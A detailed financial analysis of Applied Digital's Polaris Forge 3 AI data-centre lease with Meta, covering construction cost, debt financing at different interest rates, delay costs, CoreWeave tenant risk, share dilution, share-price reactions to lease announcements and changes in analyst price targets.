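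Applied Digital has not published a construction cost for Polaris Forge 3. The best guide is Delta Forge 1, a nearly identical campus in Louisiana. Louisiana Economic Development put that investment at $3.6 billion, or $12 million per megawatt of critical IT load. This figure is very unlikely to include the tenant's chips, since 100,000 or more of them would alone cost billions of dollars. JPMorgan estimates that Meta's three campuses need $9.7 billion in financing, which is also $12 million per megawatt, although that estimate may exclude money already spent.

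In October 2025 Applied Digital expected a 300-megawatt campus at Harwood to cost $3 billion, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. That is $10 million per megawatt if the 300 megawatts referred to critical IT load. It may have referred to gross capacity, since Harwood needs about 280 megawatts of utility power for a critical IT load of 200. In that case the cost is $15 million per megawatt of critical IT load.

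The company's borrowing is consistent with the higher figure. Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* for the same call reports that Applied Digital expected to borrow 70% of the cost of its Ellendale buildings. If it borrowed the same share at Harwood, the $2.15 billion of notes it sold for that campus would imply a total cost of about $3.1 billion.

| Cost per MW of critical IT load | Basis | Cost of 300 MW | Yield on $450 million a year |
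|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Harwood, if the estimate was for 300 MW of IT load | $3.0 billion | 15.0% |
| $12 million | Delta Forge 1 | $3.6 billion | 12.5% |
| $15 million | Harwood, if the estimate was for 200 MW of IT load | $4.5 billion | 10.0% |

Cummins's "low double digits" fits a cost of $12 million to $15 million per megawatt much better than $10 million. At $12 million, the yield would start lower if the rent rises every year. For example, first-year rent of $421 million would yield about 10.3%.

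### Interest at 7% and at 9.25%

Applied Digital has sold three large issues of project notes for its AI campuses:

| Issue | Buildings | Amount | Interest rate | Sold at | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | First two AI buildings at Ellendale, 250 MW | $2.35 billion | 9.25% | 97% of face value | $9.4 million |
| March 2026 | Harwood, 200 MW | $2.15 billion | 6.75% | 98% | $10.8 million |
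| June 2026 | Third AI building at Ellendale, 150 MW | $1.59 billion | 7.00% | 100% | $10.6 million |

Applied Digital received $97 for every $100 of November notes it must repay, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Seeks $1.59 Billion Debt Raise*. At that price, the notes cost the company about 10% a year. The March notes cost about 7.2% on the same basis. CoreWeave is the tenant behind both the most expensive issue and the June issue, so the fall in rates did not depend on finding a stronger tenant. By June the company had opened its first AI building, and CoreWeave had strengthened its leases with guarantees.

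The next table assumes that Applied Digital borrows $3.5 billion for Polaris Forge 3, nearly the whole cost at $12 million per megawatt. It compares two ways of handling the debt, paying only the interest or repaying the loan in equal annual amounts over the 15-year lease:

| | At 7% | At 9.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Rent after running costs | $450 million | $450 million |
| Annual interest | $245 million | $324 million |
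| **Left after interest** | **$205 million** | **$126 million** |
| Annual payment to clear the debt in 15 years | $384 million | $441 million |
| **Left after interest and repayment** | **$66 million** | **$9 million** |

The higher rate adds $79 million a year in interest. The rent covers interest at either rate, so Cummins is right that there is a spread. But if the company uses the rent to clear the debt during the base term, little remains for shareholders at 7% and almost nothing at 9.25%. Their main reward would be a debt-free campus in 2042, with a large grid connection. Its value depends on whether Meta renews or another tenant wants a 15-year-old data center.

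Mohmand said that one more percentage point of interest would not really change the economics. That is true for the lenders, who would still get paid, but it understates the effect on shareholders. An extra point on $3.5 billion of debt costs $35 million a year, about a sixth of what is left after interest at 7%.

Meta's credit should help Polaris Forge 3 borrow at the lower end of the range. But Prior reported in November that higher Treasury yields and wider credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) were raising the company's costs. Cummins said construction loans and the bond market were still available.

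The debt also doesn't carry Meta's credit rating. Applied Digital's July results describe its tenants' credit in detail but give no rating for its own notes. Until the halls open, lenders also face the kind of construction risk that Fitch saw at Cipher Mining. Once Meta is paying rent, Applied Digital may be able to refinance the construction debt more cheaply.

### What a six-month delay would cost

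If the whole campus opened six months late with all $3.5 billion borrowed, the extra interest would be about $123 million at 7% or $162 million at 9.25%. Earning that back would take about seven months of the campus's margin after interest at the lower rate and 15 months at the higher rate.

A delay would also postpone about $250 million in rent, and any compensation Applied Digital owes Meta would add to the cost. The company could recover some of the interest it pays by earning interest on unspent cash. A delay to only one of the two buildings would cost roughly half as much.

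Even if a project finishes on time, interest is due before rent begins. Basis Desk's *Applied Digital Files SEC Update on 150 MW AI Factories* (2026) cites a November investor presentation that gives 14 to 18 months as the standard time to build a 150-megawatt data center. Borrowing $3.5 billion at 7% for that long would cost $286 million to $368 million, less any interest earned on the cash. If the $3.6 billion figure for Delta Forge 1 excludes this interest, the yield on a similar campus is closer to 11.5% than 12.5%.

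The company also now allows at least 14 months for construction, up from the 12-month minimum in its earlier range of 12 to 18 months. A building begun in July 2026 would be finished in September 2027 at the earliest, so Polaris Forge 3 could meet its August target only if a hall opened before the rest.

### How Applied Digital is paying for Polaris Forge 3

Polaris Forge 3 is almost certainly part of the roughly 800 megawatts that Cummins said on 2 November still lacked committed financing. The three note issues cover 600 of the 1,410 megawatts then under lease, leaving 810, the total of Meta's three campuses. Prior reported that Cummins also said the tenants for the unfunded capacity were rated AA or better, close to the top of the scale, which points to Meta rather than CoreWeave.

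None of the project loans in the July results is for Polaris Forge 3. On 4 May, Applied Digital (2026) announced a $300 million *bridge loan*, a short-term loan meant to be replaced by longer-term debt, for the third AI building at Ellendale. The company repaid it with money from the June notes. Polaris Forge 3 could get a similar loan, but the company had not announced one by July.

Applied Digital has a credit line it can use for early work at any campus. The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Secures $350M Revolver as CoreWeave Lease Move Takes Shape* reported that the company may draw on it before or after it signs a lease. Lenders later raised their commitment to $430 million, with room for another $120 million. The full $550 million would pay for about 15% of a $3.6 billion campus.

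Applied Digital also has its own cash, which Scott put at about $2.9 billion at the end of August. That is $800 million less than the total given elsewhere for the same date, probably because his figure leaves out some restricted cash. The money would not last long at the pace of the August quarter, when capital spending was about $2.07 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026). Lenders provided much of the company's cash for Ellendale and Harwood, so the company cannot simply move all of its cash to Polaris Forge 3.

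Another source is *preferred equity*, which is paid after lenders but before ordinary shareholders. Macquarie, the Australian financial group, holds preferred equity in Applied Digital's campuses that carries a 12.75% return. The yield estimated above for Polaris Forge 3 is 12.5%, so money raised this way would cost slightly more than the campus would earn on it.

JPMorgan's analysts expected debt to provide about 80% of the financing for Meta's campuses. For a $3.6 billion campus, that means about $2.9 billion of debt and $700 million from other sources. If all of the $700 million were preferred equity at 12.75%, shareholders would be left with about $160 million a year with debt at 7%, and about $90 million with debt at 9.25%, before any repayment of principal.

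It is unclear how much preferred equity, if any, has gone into Polaris Forge 3. At the end of May, Applied Digital's balance sheet showed $1.96 billion of *redeemable noncontrolling interest*, up from none a year earlier. These are outside investors' stakes in its subsidiaries that the company may have to buy back. Macquarie presumably holds much of this. The company does not count these stakes as debt, so its debt figure understates what other investors must receive before shareholders do.

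Mohmand expects to complete the project debt for Polaris Forge 3 in the first quarter of 2027, late in the construction of the first building. If that building costs $1.8 billion, started in July 2026 and takes 14 months, steady spending would reach about $1 billion by the end of February. The actual amount could be quite different because builders and suppliers do not bill evenly, but Applied Digital probably has to commit hundreds of millions of dollars before the main lenders commit anything. If those lenders then asked for too high a rate, Applied Digital could either accept it or slow the work and risk the penalties in its lease.

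On 7 December Applied Digital proposed $1.49 billion of notes, apparently for Delta Forge 1, since the filing names that campus's tenant. Judging by the earlier issues, the amount would be about right for one 150-megawatt building. The interest rate on these notes will be the best available guide to the rate on Polaris Forge 3's debt, because the two campuses evidently have the same tenant and neither has opened.

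### Why interest exceeds rent

Applied Digital's interest expense was higher than its base rent in the quarter to August 2026. Scott gave interest of $113.1 million and base rent of $65.8 million, while Prior gave interest of $77.4 million. Prior's figure is probably lower because it subtracts the interest the company earned on its cash, as the company's published results do. The three note issues support $113.1 million as the figure before that subtraction, since their interest comes to about $118 million in a full quarter and the June notes were outstanding for only part of this one.

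A gap like this is normal during construction. Applied Digital was paying interest on debt for 600 megawatts but collecting rent on an average of only about 140. Full rent on the 250 megawatts now open at Ellendale should be about $117 million a quarter, nearly equal to the interest on all three debt issues. With the third Ellendale building and Harwood open as well, rent would be about $267 million a quarter, more than twice the interest.

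New borrowing will probably push interest above rent again before then. JPMorgan estimates $7.8 billion more debt for Meta's campuses, which would add about $137 million of interest a quarter at 7%. Interest could therefore exceed rent for part of 2027 even if every building is on time, and the comparison will be a poor measure of whether the leases are profitable.

The gap becomes dangerous if the money set aside for interest runs out before the halls open, because the project company may then default while its building is still months from earning rent. The size of these reserves therefore matters more than one quarter's loss. The Energy Mag reports that part of the money raised in the June issue went into such a reserve.

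The year to May 2028 looks like the tightest. Tenants are due to pay at least $1.58 billion of rent that year, while interest on the existing notes and another $7.8 billion of debt at 7% would be about $1.02 billion. But about $1.11 billion of that rent must come from halls that were not open in October 2026. If delays cut the new rent in half, total rent would fall to about $1.02 billion, leaving nothing after interest for running costs, head office or Macquarie. Applied Digital could draw on cash reserves for a time, but it would be a bad time to seek more loans.

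More than 80% of the company's debt principal is due in the year to May 2031 or later, according to Scott, which leaves time to finish the campuses. But all three note issues, which total $6.1 billion, mature in 2030 or 2031, when their leases will still have about a decade to run. The company will have to refinance most of that sum or repay it from other sources. Occupied buildings that earn rent should be easier to borrow against than construction sites, but interest rates may have changed by then.

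### What is left for shareholders

Applied Digital had 224.9 million shares outstanding in May 2025 and 287.9 million a year later. By the end of August 2026 it had 297.1 million (Pawar, 2026, *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2027 Earnings*), a rise of 32% in 15 months. Selling shares to raise money explains only part of the increase. In the year to May 2026, the company raised $196 million from sales of common stock and recorded $220 million of stock awards as an expense.

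Further sales could dilute shareholders much more, depending on the price. JPMorgan's estimate implies that about $1.9 billion of the funding for Meta's campuses would not come from debt. If Applied Digital raised all of it by selling shares at $23.81, the closing price on 7 October, it would need to issue about 80 million, increasing its August share count by 27%. At $12.22, the close on 24 November, it would need to issue about 155 million, an increase of 52%. The company can use cash and preferred equity instead, so these are upper limits at those prices, but a weak share price can make each campus less valuable to existing shareholders.

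Reported profits may also take years to appear. In the August quarter, common shareholders' loss from continuing operations was $221.0 million. Scott noted that this included two unusual items, a $67.5 million non-cash accounting charge on an investment and $41.3 million in one-off stock awards. Without them, the loss would have been about $112 million. Adjusted EBITDA, which measures earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs, was $64.4 million, little more than half the interest.

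Depreciation, the accounting charge for buildings and equipment wearing out, helps explain why analysts expect losses through the year to May 2029. The charge for the first Ellendale building is about $56 million a year. If the charge for Polaris Forge 3 were three times that, or about $169 million, the $205 million left after interest at 7% would shrink to a profit of about $36 million. At 9.25%, the campus would lose about $43 million, although it would still bring in more cash than it paid in interest.

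### CoreWeave's finances

CoreWeave's problems could affect Polaris Forge 3 even though it has no part in the lease. CoreWeave pays all the base rent that Applied Digital now collects, because Ellendale is Applied Digital's only AI campus in operation. CoreWeave's leases also support $3.94 billion of the $6.1 billion in project notes.

In November, CoreWeave expected to pay between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion of interest in a single quarter. Scott reported that its bonds due in 2031 were yielding close to 18%. Investors demand a yield that high only when they see a serious chance that the borrower won't pay in full. The A3 rating that helped Applied Digital's leases in the spring applied to particular CoreWeave debt, and the 18% yield shows that investors consider some of its other debt much riskier. CoreWeave itself guarantees the Ellendale leases, so the guarantees would be least useful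 if CoreWeave ran short of money, which is when Applied Digital would need them. The $50 million letter of credit would survive a CoreWeave bankruptcy, but it covers less than two months' rent on the leases it supports.

Applied Digital responds that its leases are take-or-pay. New Project Media's *ORIGINATION* reports that the leases also set conditions for any company that takes one over, and that Cummins said newer contracts gave the landlord better terms on cancellation and transfer. In November he called Applied Digital "effectively a highly technical real estate business", to distinguish it from cloud companies that must keep finding users for their chips.

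That answer is sound while CoreWeave is solvent but weaker in a bankruptcy, when CoreWeave might be able to abandon its leases. Even then, CoreWeave would have good reason to keep its Ellendale halls, since it needs working data centers to earn anything. Its rent to Applied Digital, about $730 million a year once all three buildings are open, is also small compared with its interest bill of more than $4 billion a year. A restructuring could therefore cut CoreWeave's debt without changing its rent.

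If CoreWeave left, today's rents would favor Applied Digital, since the November tenant agreed to pay more per megawatt than CoreWeave does. But CoreWeave is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, and Applied Digital would then be competing with many other landlords for tenants.

A CoreWeave default would most immediately threaten Polaris Forge 3's financing. It would not directly reduce the rent behind the project debt, which will be secured on Meta's lease. But Applied Digital would lose the only AI rent it has before the other campuses open, and lenders might ask for more interest or a larger contribution from the company. That would matter most in early 2027, when Mohmand plans to complete the loan.

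## How the share price reacted in May 2026 and afterwards

Applied Digital's shares rose about 21.5%, from about $39.52 to $48.02, on the first full trading day after the company announced the Polaris Forge 3 lease. Six months later, on 24 November, they closed at $12.22.

The company's stock-market value fell along with its share price, from roughly $13.7 billion to $3.7 billion. A share split, which divides each share into several cheaper ones, does not explain the lower price. The company had about 286 million shares in mid-May and 302 million in mid-November, according to Equibles' *Applied Digital Corp* (2026), and even a two-for-one split would have doubled the number. ChartExchange's *Applied Digital Corporation Common Stock* (2026) dates the company's last split to April 2022, when it merged every six shares into one.

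### From the announcement to the next close

Applied Digital published the news on Wednesday 20 May, after the regular trading session had ended at 4 pm in New York. The price then moved as follows:

| Time | Price | Change from the 20 May close |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May, close | about $39.52 | |
| 20 May, about 7:20 pm | $42.30 or more | more than 7% |
| 21 May, before the open | $43.60 | 10.3% |
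| 21 May, close | about $48.02 | 21.5% |
| 22 May, close | $45.87 | 16% |
| 26 May, close | $45.14 | 14% |

The evening figure comes from Ashraf (2026), *APLD Stock Rallies After Hours On Massive New $7.5 Billion Hyperscaler Lease*. The first two closes are calculated from early-morning prices and percentage changes in two Benzinga articles. *Applied Digital Extends Rally After Major AI Campus Deal, Expansion Push* (2026) gave a price of $43.60, up 10.32% from the previous close. A day later, *Applied Digital Shares Slump Friday Despite Landmark AI Campus Lease* (2026) gave $47.59, down 0.90%. The last two closes come from AJ Bell's *Applied Digital Corp (APLD)* (2026). By 26 May, two trading days after the jump, the shares had lost about a third of the gain.

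Applied Digital's shares rose less on 21 May than on 6 February 2026, when they gained 25.5%, from $27.85 to $34.95, according to the daily prices in Stoculator's *Applied Digital Corporation (APLD) NASDAQ* (2026). This contradicts Kumaresan's claim in *APLD, BE, GFS Stocks Hit 52-Week Highs* (2026) that 21 May was the company's best day in more than 12 years.

### Why the evening price was a poor guide

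Investors can trade Nasdaq shares electronically between 4 pm and 8 pm, but few do. On 17 April, investors traded about 19.8 million Applied Digital shares in the regular session and only about 106,000 in the first hour after it, according to ChartExchange. On 15 May they traded 1.5 million in the evening, still less than a tenth of the day's trading.

When few orders are waiting, a modest purchase can move the price a long way. Suppose sellers are offering 1,000 shares at $40, 1,000 at $41 and 1,000 at $42. A buyer who wants 2,500 at once will take all the shares at $40 and $41 and 500 at $42, and $42 becomes the latest price. In the regular session, tens of thousands of shares might be on offer at $40, and the same order would barely move the price. Big news brings in more traders, so the evening of 20 May was probably busier than usual, but many large investors wait for the regular session.

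The share price's first move after news can be too small or too large. In May, the first move was about a third of the rise that followed. On 7 October, after Applied Digital published its quarterly results, the shares rose 4.7% to $24.94 by 8 pm, according to YCharts' *Applied Digital Corp. (APLD)* (2026). They closed the next day at $23.85, almost exactly their price before the results, according to Webull's *Applied Digital*.

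### How much of the rise came from the lease

The wider market explains very little of the 21.5% rise in Applied Digital's shares. On 21 May the S&P 500 rose 0.2% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.1%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). The shares' *beta*, the percentage they tend to move for each 1% move in the market, was 4.65 over the six months to mid-May, so a 0.2% rise in the market would predict a gain of less than 1%.

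Other AI companies are a better comparison. An index of chip makers rose 1.3%, while Nvidia fell 1.8% despite strong results. Bloom Energy rose 9% and GlobalFoundries 14%, but Bloom also had news of a fuel-cell contract, and GlobalFoundries had news of a federal funding plan.

Shares in the companies most like Applied Digital, other bitcoin miners that have moved into AI, were already rising on 20 May, before the lease news. IREN gained 10.4% that day, Cipher 3.6% and Core Scientific 1.2%, according to ForkLog's *Bitcoin miners' shares rally after Nvidia's results*. ForkLog credited Nvidia's results, but Nvidia usually publishes after the close, so investors were probably buying in anticipation. It is unclear how these shares performed on 21 May. If they rose strongly again, part of Applied Digital's gain came from the evidence of demand for AI computing in Nvidia's results, not from the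 lease.

Applied Digital's shares had also fallen 15% in the four trading days after 14 May, when they closed at $46.71. The jump on 21 May left them only about 3% above that close. Some buyers may simply have thought the shares had become cheap.

Even without a lease announcement, the shares moved by an average of about 5% a day in the 56 trading days before the April lease, and by more than 10% on eight of those days. A rise of 21.5% is about four times that average, which is too large to dismiss as ordinary noise. The lease was probably the main cause, since the price began to climb within hours of the announcement and the market was flat the next day, but attributing the whole 21.5% to the lease would overstate its effect.

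### What investors learned on 21 May

A share price already includes some allowance for news that investors expect. If they believe that a lease worth V dollars a share has a probability p of being signed, the price already includes p × V. Signing the lease adds the rest:

rise = (1 − p) × V

For example, if investors considered a lease worth $10 a share 40% likely, its announcement would add $6 to the share price. If they had been certain of it, the announcement would not have moved the price, however valuable the lease. The rise in May therefore shows that investors had not fully expected a second lease so soon, or had expected worse terms.

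The size of the rise is harder to justify. The shares gained $8.50 each, adding about $2.4 billion to the company's market value. Polaris Forge 3 might leave roughly $205 million a year after interest at 7%, before any debt repayment, so it would take nearly 12 years to generate $2.4 billion. Investors had probably also raised their expectations for later leases, or else they paid too much.

Kumaresan wrote that the lease had changed the company's image from that of a speculative developer "with execution risk". But the construction risk remained. Investors who bought on 21 May could only guess at the campus's cost, the interest rate on its financing and its power supply, so the share price is not evidence that the campus will open on time or make a profit.

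### The reactions to the other leases

If investors had come to expect regular leases, each new one should have moved the price less. The first-day changes do not show that pattern:

| Lease announced | Close before | Next close | Change | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | $32.43 | $36.35 | +12% | $33.67 on 27 April |
| 20 May | about $39.52 | about $48.02 | +21.5% | $45.14 on 26 May |
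| 8 June | unclear | unclear | unclear | $42.70 on 12 June |
| 23 November | about $11.50 | about $13.80 | +20% | $12.22 on 24 November |

April is the most useful comparison for May, because the two leases were almost identical in size, rent and tenant. The May lease should have been less of a surprise, but the share price moved nearly twice as much after it. Investors may have doubted that the customer would return within a month. The recent fall in the shares and Nvidia's results could also account for much of the difference.

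The shares rose nearly 9% in after-hours trading following the announcement of an additional lease in June (Bhowmik, *APLD Stock Surges Nearly 9% After-Hours*, 2026). That was more than they rose on the evening of 20 May, though a comparison of two after-hours prices is weak evidence. By Friday 12 June the shares were at $42.70, about 11% below their 21 May close, despite the new lease. On Monday 15 June, a week after the lease news, they rose 8.8% (MarketBeat, *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Stock Price Up 8.8%*, 2026).

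Applied Digital's shares fell 17.8% on Friday 20 November. IREN fell 18.0% and CoreWeave 12.0% the same day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Breaks to a New Yearly Low at $5.44* (2026), so most of the fall was not specific to Applied Digital. Applied Digital's shares rose 20% on Monday, when the company announced the November lease, but they were still slightly below Thursday's level.

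AI shares also rose generally that Monday, after Nvidia restored Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Moadel (2026) in *Applied Digital Is Down 33% in a Month*. Because the rally and the lease came on the same day, nobody can say how much of the 20% rise each caused. Short sellers may have added to it, since they often rush to buy when a price jumps. In mid-November they had borrowed and sold about a fifth of the company's shares, hoping to buy them back for less.

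On Tuesday the shares fell about 11%, leaving them about 6% above Friday's close. In April they also lost about two-thirds of their first-day gain within two trading days. This quick fading has been a more consistent pattern than a decline in the size of the gains from one lease to the next.

In dollars, however, November's reaction was the smallest of the three with known closing prices. The 20% rise added about $0.7 billion to the company's value, compared with $1.1 billion in April and $2.4 billion in May, although the November tenant agreed to the highest rent. The main reason is that the shares were much cheaper by then.

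### From $48 to $12

The shares closed as high as $49.65 after 26 May but had fallen to $24.29 by 1 September. About two-thirds of the fall between the 21 May and 24 November closes had happened by then. Concern about the cost of financing the campuses was prominent in November, but it cannot by itself explain a fall that mostly happened months earlier.

| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| 21 May | about $48.02 |
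| 1 September | $24.29 |
| 22 September | $28.54 |
| 23 October | $18.25 |
| 13 November | $15.97 |
| 20 November | about $11.50 |
| 24 November | $12.22 |

Much of the autumn decline was sector-wide. In the month to 24 November, Applied Digital fell 33%, IREN 48% and CoreWeave 22%. Cipher fell from $14.57 on 7 October to a low of $5.44 on 20 November. These companies have very different customers and debts, so the most likely causes are ones they share, such as doubts about AI spending or higher borrowing costs.

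According to Prior, Applied Digital's shares were about 46% lower on 5 December than a year earlier, while the median company in its industry group had fallen 26%. Over the previous five years, Applied Digital had gained about 437% and the group's median company had lost 16%. The group is a poor comparison because it covers IT consulting and similar services, and few of its members build data centers with borrowed money.

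Neither the share price's jump in May nor its later fall proves whether Polaris Forge 3 will succeed. The tenant owes the same rent under the lease whether the shares trade at $48 or $12.

### How analysts changed their price targets

A *price target* is usually an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth in about 12 months. Three brokerages raised their targets on 21 May: Needham to $66, Lake Street to $70 and Citizens to $60. The average target across analysts rose from $48.29 that morning to $54.71 a day later. Craig-Hallum raised its target from $75 to $79 the day after the June lease.

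Needham's John Todaro argued that the lease made future revenue easier to predict and reduced the risk of spending on the North Dakota campus, according to *Needham says Polaris Forge 3 lease agreement could drive Applied Digital stock* (Khan, 2026). He also took the signing of a second lease in under 30 days as proof that the company moves quickly, and expected its experience with liquid cooling to let it charge more than older data centers. The point about revenue is sound, but signing leases quickly doesn't show that the company can build quickly.

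In early October Google (2026) listed nine analysts with an average price target of $60.07, higher than in May, although the shares had almost halved to about $25. The May and October averages may cover different analysts. Individual targets ranged from $22 to $83, so they gave investors little guidance.

By late November the analysts had split:

| Brokerage | Earlier target | New target | Rise needed from $12.22 |
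|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid Capital | $83 | $40 | 227% |
| Roth Capital | $35 | $28 | 129% |
| Needham | $70 | $70 | 473% |
| JonesTrading | $70 | $70 | 473% |

Lucid cut its price target on the day of the November lease but still recommended the shares. Roth cut its target a day later, although it welcomed the higher rent. The lease is therefore unlikely to have caused either cut. The fall in the share price and the cost of borrowing are more plausible reasons, and Scott treated borrowing costs as central to the debate about the company.

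Scott calculated that Lucid's $40 target would value Applied Digital at about 6 times the revenue analysts expect in the year to May 2028. Over the previous three years, investors had paid an average of 11 times expected sales. Lucid's target depends mainly on rent arriving on schedule. The $70 targets at Needham and JonesTrading imply about 11 times sales on the same revenue forecast, so they also depend on investors valuing the company as highly relative to sales as they used to.
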